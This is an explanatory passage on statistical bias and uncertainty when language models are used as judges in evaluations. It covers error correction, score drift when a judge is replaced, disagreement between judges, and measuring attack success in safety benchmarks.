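Correction can also widen a false lead. Suppose two systems are both 70% correct, and the judge passes 95% of each system's correct answers. It catches 80% of system A's mistakes but only 60% of system B's, perhaps because B's wrong answers sound more convincing. The raw pass rates are then 72.5% for A and 78.5% for B. If the analyst corrects both with the error rates measured on A, the results are 70% and 78%. B's false lead grows from 6 points to 8 because the correction divides the gap by 0.75 (0.95 + 0.80 − 1).

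*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with real answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions from many academic subjects. The judge, Mistral Large, graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
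| Older formula, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Older formula, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and its interval still excluded zero. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ found the right winner but exaggerated the lead. In mathematics, the difference in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still produced a false winner. Checking for a difference in J can therefore reveal a problem with the shared correction, but finding no clear difference doesn't show that the correction is safe to use.

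Judges have treated systems unequally in other studies too. Chen and colleagues estimated GPT-4o-mini's Se + Sp at 1.43 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.14 when it compared Claude with Qwen3-235B. Each estimate rests on fewer than 50 votes, so chance may explain part of the difference. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a second LLM confirmed 79% of an automatic scorer's positive verdicts under one experimental condition and 97% under another. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge ranked code much as a human rater did but made the gap between two kinds of code 2.8 times as large as the rater did. Nearly all the disagreement concerned one of the two kinds, though the comparison rests on one rater and 20 pairs.

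### Replacing the judge

Replacing the judge can change scores as much as changing the format. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 series. They examined 18 upgrades from one model to the next on three datasets of paired answers. Only two upgrades changed accuracy by more than chance could explain, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the second smallest. The smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and the MiniMax judges still changed 12% to 15% of theirs.

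Two formats can also be equally accurate but differ in leniency. If half of the answers are correct, the lenient and strict formats in the invented example are both 87.5% accurate, but their pass rates are 57.5% and 42.5%.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) measured the scores that old and new versions of three open-weight judges gave to the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt.

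| Replacement | Change in the average, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | Different level |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (may be chance) | 39% | Different order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 93% of proposals get the same score |

Running the same version twice also changes part of the top 30%. The new versions increased that change by 12, 35 and 14 percentage points.

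An analyst can correct Qwen's average with labelled items, but the scores of individual proposals will still be inconsistent with the old ones. Although Gemma's average changed little, adding a constant cannot correct its scores, because the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter with the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient with the strongest third. The new Mistral version has lost most of its ability to distinguish proposals, so correcting its scores would help little. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of its scores, so the failure depended on the prompt as well as the model.

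In the same study, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and their scores fell on opposite sides of a fixed cut-off for 33% of proposals. Recalibration reduced this to 19%. Before switching judges, Zhang and Yang recommend running about 200 calls on a small set of proposals of known quality. The analyst checks first whether one score dominates, then whether the order of the proposals has changed, and only then whether the overall level of the scores has shifted. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds for these checks after seeing part of their data, so the procedure needs more testing.

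Analysts without human labels sometimes repeat a comparison with a second judge. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested this with five judges and 4,000 pairs of responses from nine Chatbot Arena systems. The judges' rankings correlated with the ranking from human votes at 0.17 to 0.89 (Kendall's tau). The judges gave pairwise verdicts, so overall leniency could not have caused these differences.

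For 23 pairs of systems, human votes showed a clear winner. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each picked that winner in 22 pairs, while GPT-6 Luna picked a winner in only 14 and was wrong in half of them. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree left a winner in only eight pairs, seven of them correct. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree didn't help, because their only mistake was on the same pair. Without human labels, an analyst cannot tell whether requiring agreement removes errors.

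### Safety results from different judges

In tests of whether attacks can make a model produce harmful text, the judge decides which attacks succeeded. A judge that labels responses harmful too readily is harsh on the model and lenient toward the attack. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran ten attack methods on 25 models and compared two common judges on about 5.3 million responses. The judge from the HarmBench benchmark answers yes or no, while the one from StrongREJECT gives a score, which the researchers counted as a success if it was above 0.5.

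StrongREJECT's judge, which has a stricter definition of success, consistently reported fewer successful attacks. The gap reached 24 percentage points for some models and 25 for some attacks, and it varied even among four models derived from Mistral 7B, so it is harder to correct than a constant gap would be. Two publications that use different judges can therefore rank the same models or attacks differently. Because the judges differ in model, definition and format, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of format. It also lacks the human labels needed to determine which judge is more accurate.

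Attacks that make many attempts add another distortion, because one false alarm is enough to count as a success. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k attempts is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

With a false-alarm rate f of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63% after 100 attempts. Beyer and colleagues therefore want researchers to separate attacks that get many attempts from those that get only one, and to account for the judge's false alarms.

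Beyer and colleagues also reanalysed a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. The automated judge rated about 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). When people checked the responses, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant (p ≈ 0.38). The judge had understated Claude's safety by 11 points and o1's by 4.5. The automated figures are approximate because Beyer and colleagues read them off a chart.

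They advise reporting results from several common judges and having people check about 100 responses for each new attack or defence. A sample of that size is enough to expose a badly misleading judge but not to measure its error rate precisely. Five errors in 100 responses are compatible with a true error rate of roughly 2% to 11%.

### What a report of judge scores must state

Fiedler and Yang and colleagues both give reporting checklists. Together with the effects of format, they imply that a report should state:

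- *The judge and the full prompt.* This includes the model version, its settings, the range or options in the order shown, and every description.
- *How replies became scores.* Readers need to know whether the analyst took the most likely score or a weighted average, how any normalization or pass mark works, and what happened to ties and unreadable replies. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the software silently counted some unreadable replies as votes for the first answer.
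- *The human reference.* The report should say who labelled how many answers, in which format, and whether the answers came from the systems under comparison.
- *The judge's errors for each system.* For yes/no verdicts, these are the sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, and the difference in J between systems. For graded scores, the equivalent is the average signed difference from the human ratings.
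- *The raw result, the corrected result and the method of correction.* The interval should reflect the uncertainty in both the test answers and the labelled answers.
- *Stability.* The report should give the results of one repeat with the same prompt and another with the options or answers in a different order.

If the judge is weak or its errors differ between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than searching for the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

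For the invented system, the core of such a report would be: "Using a yes/no format, the judge accepted 72.5% of 1,000 answers. On 200 human-labelled answers from the same system, half of them correct, it accepted 95% of the correct answers and 20% of the incorrect ones. The corrected pass rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from 64% to 76%."
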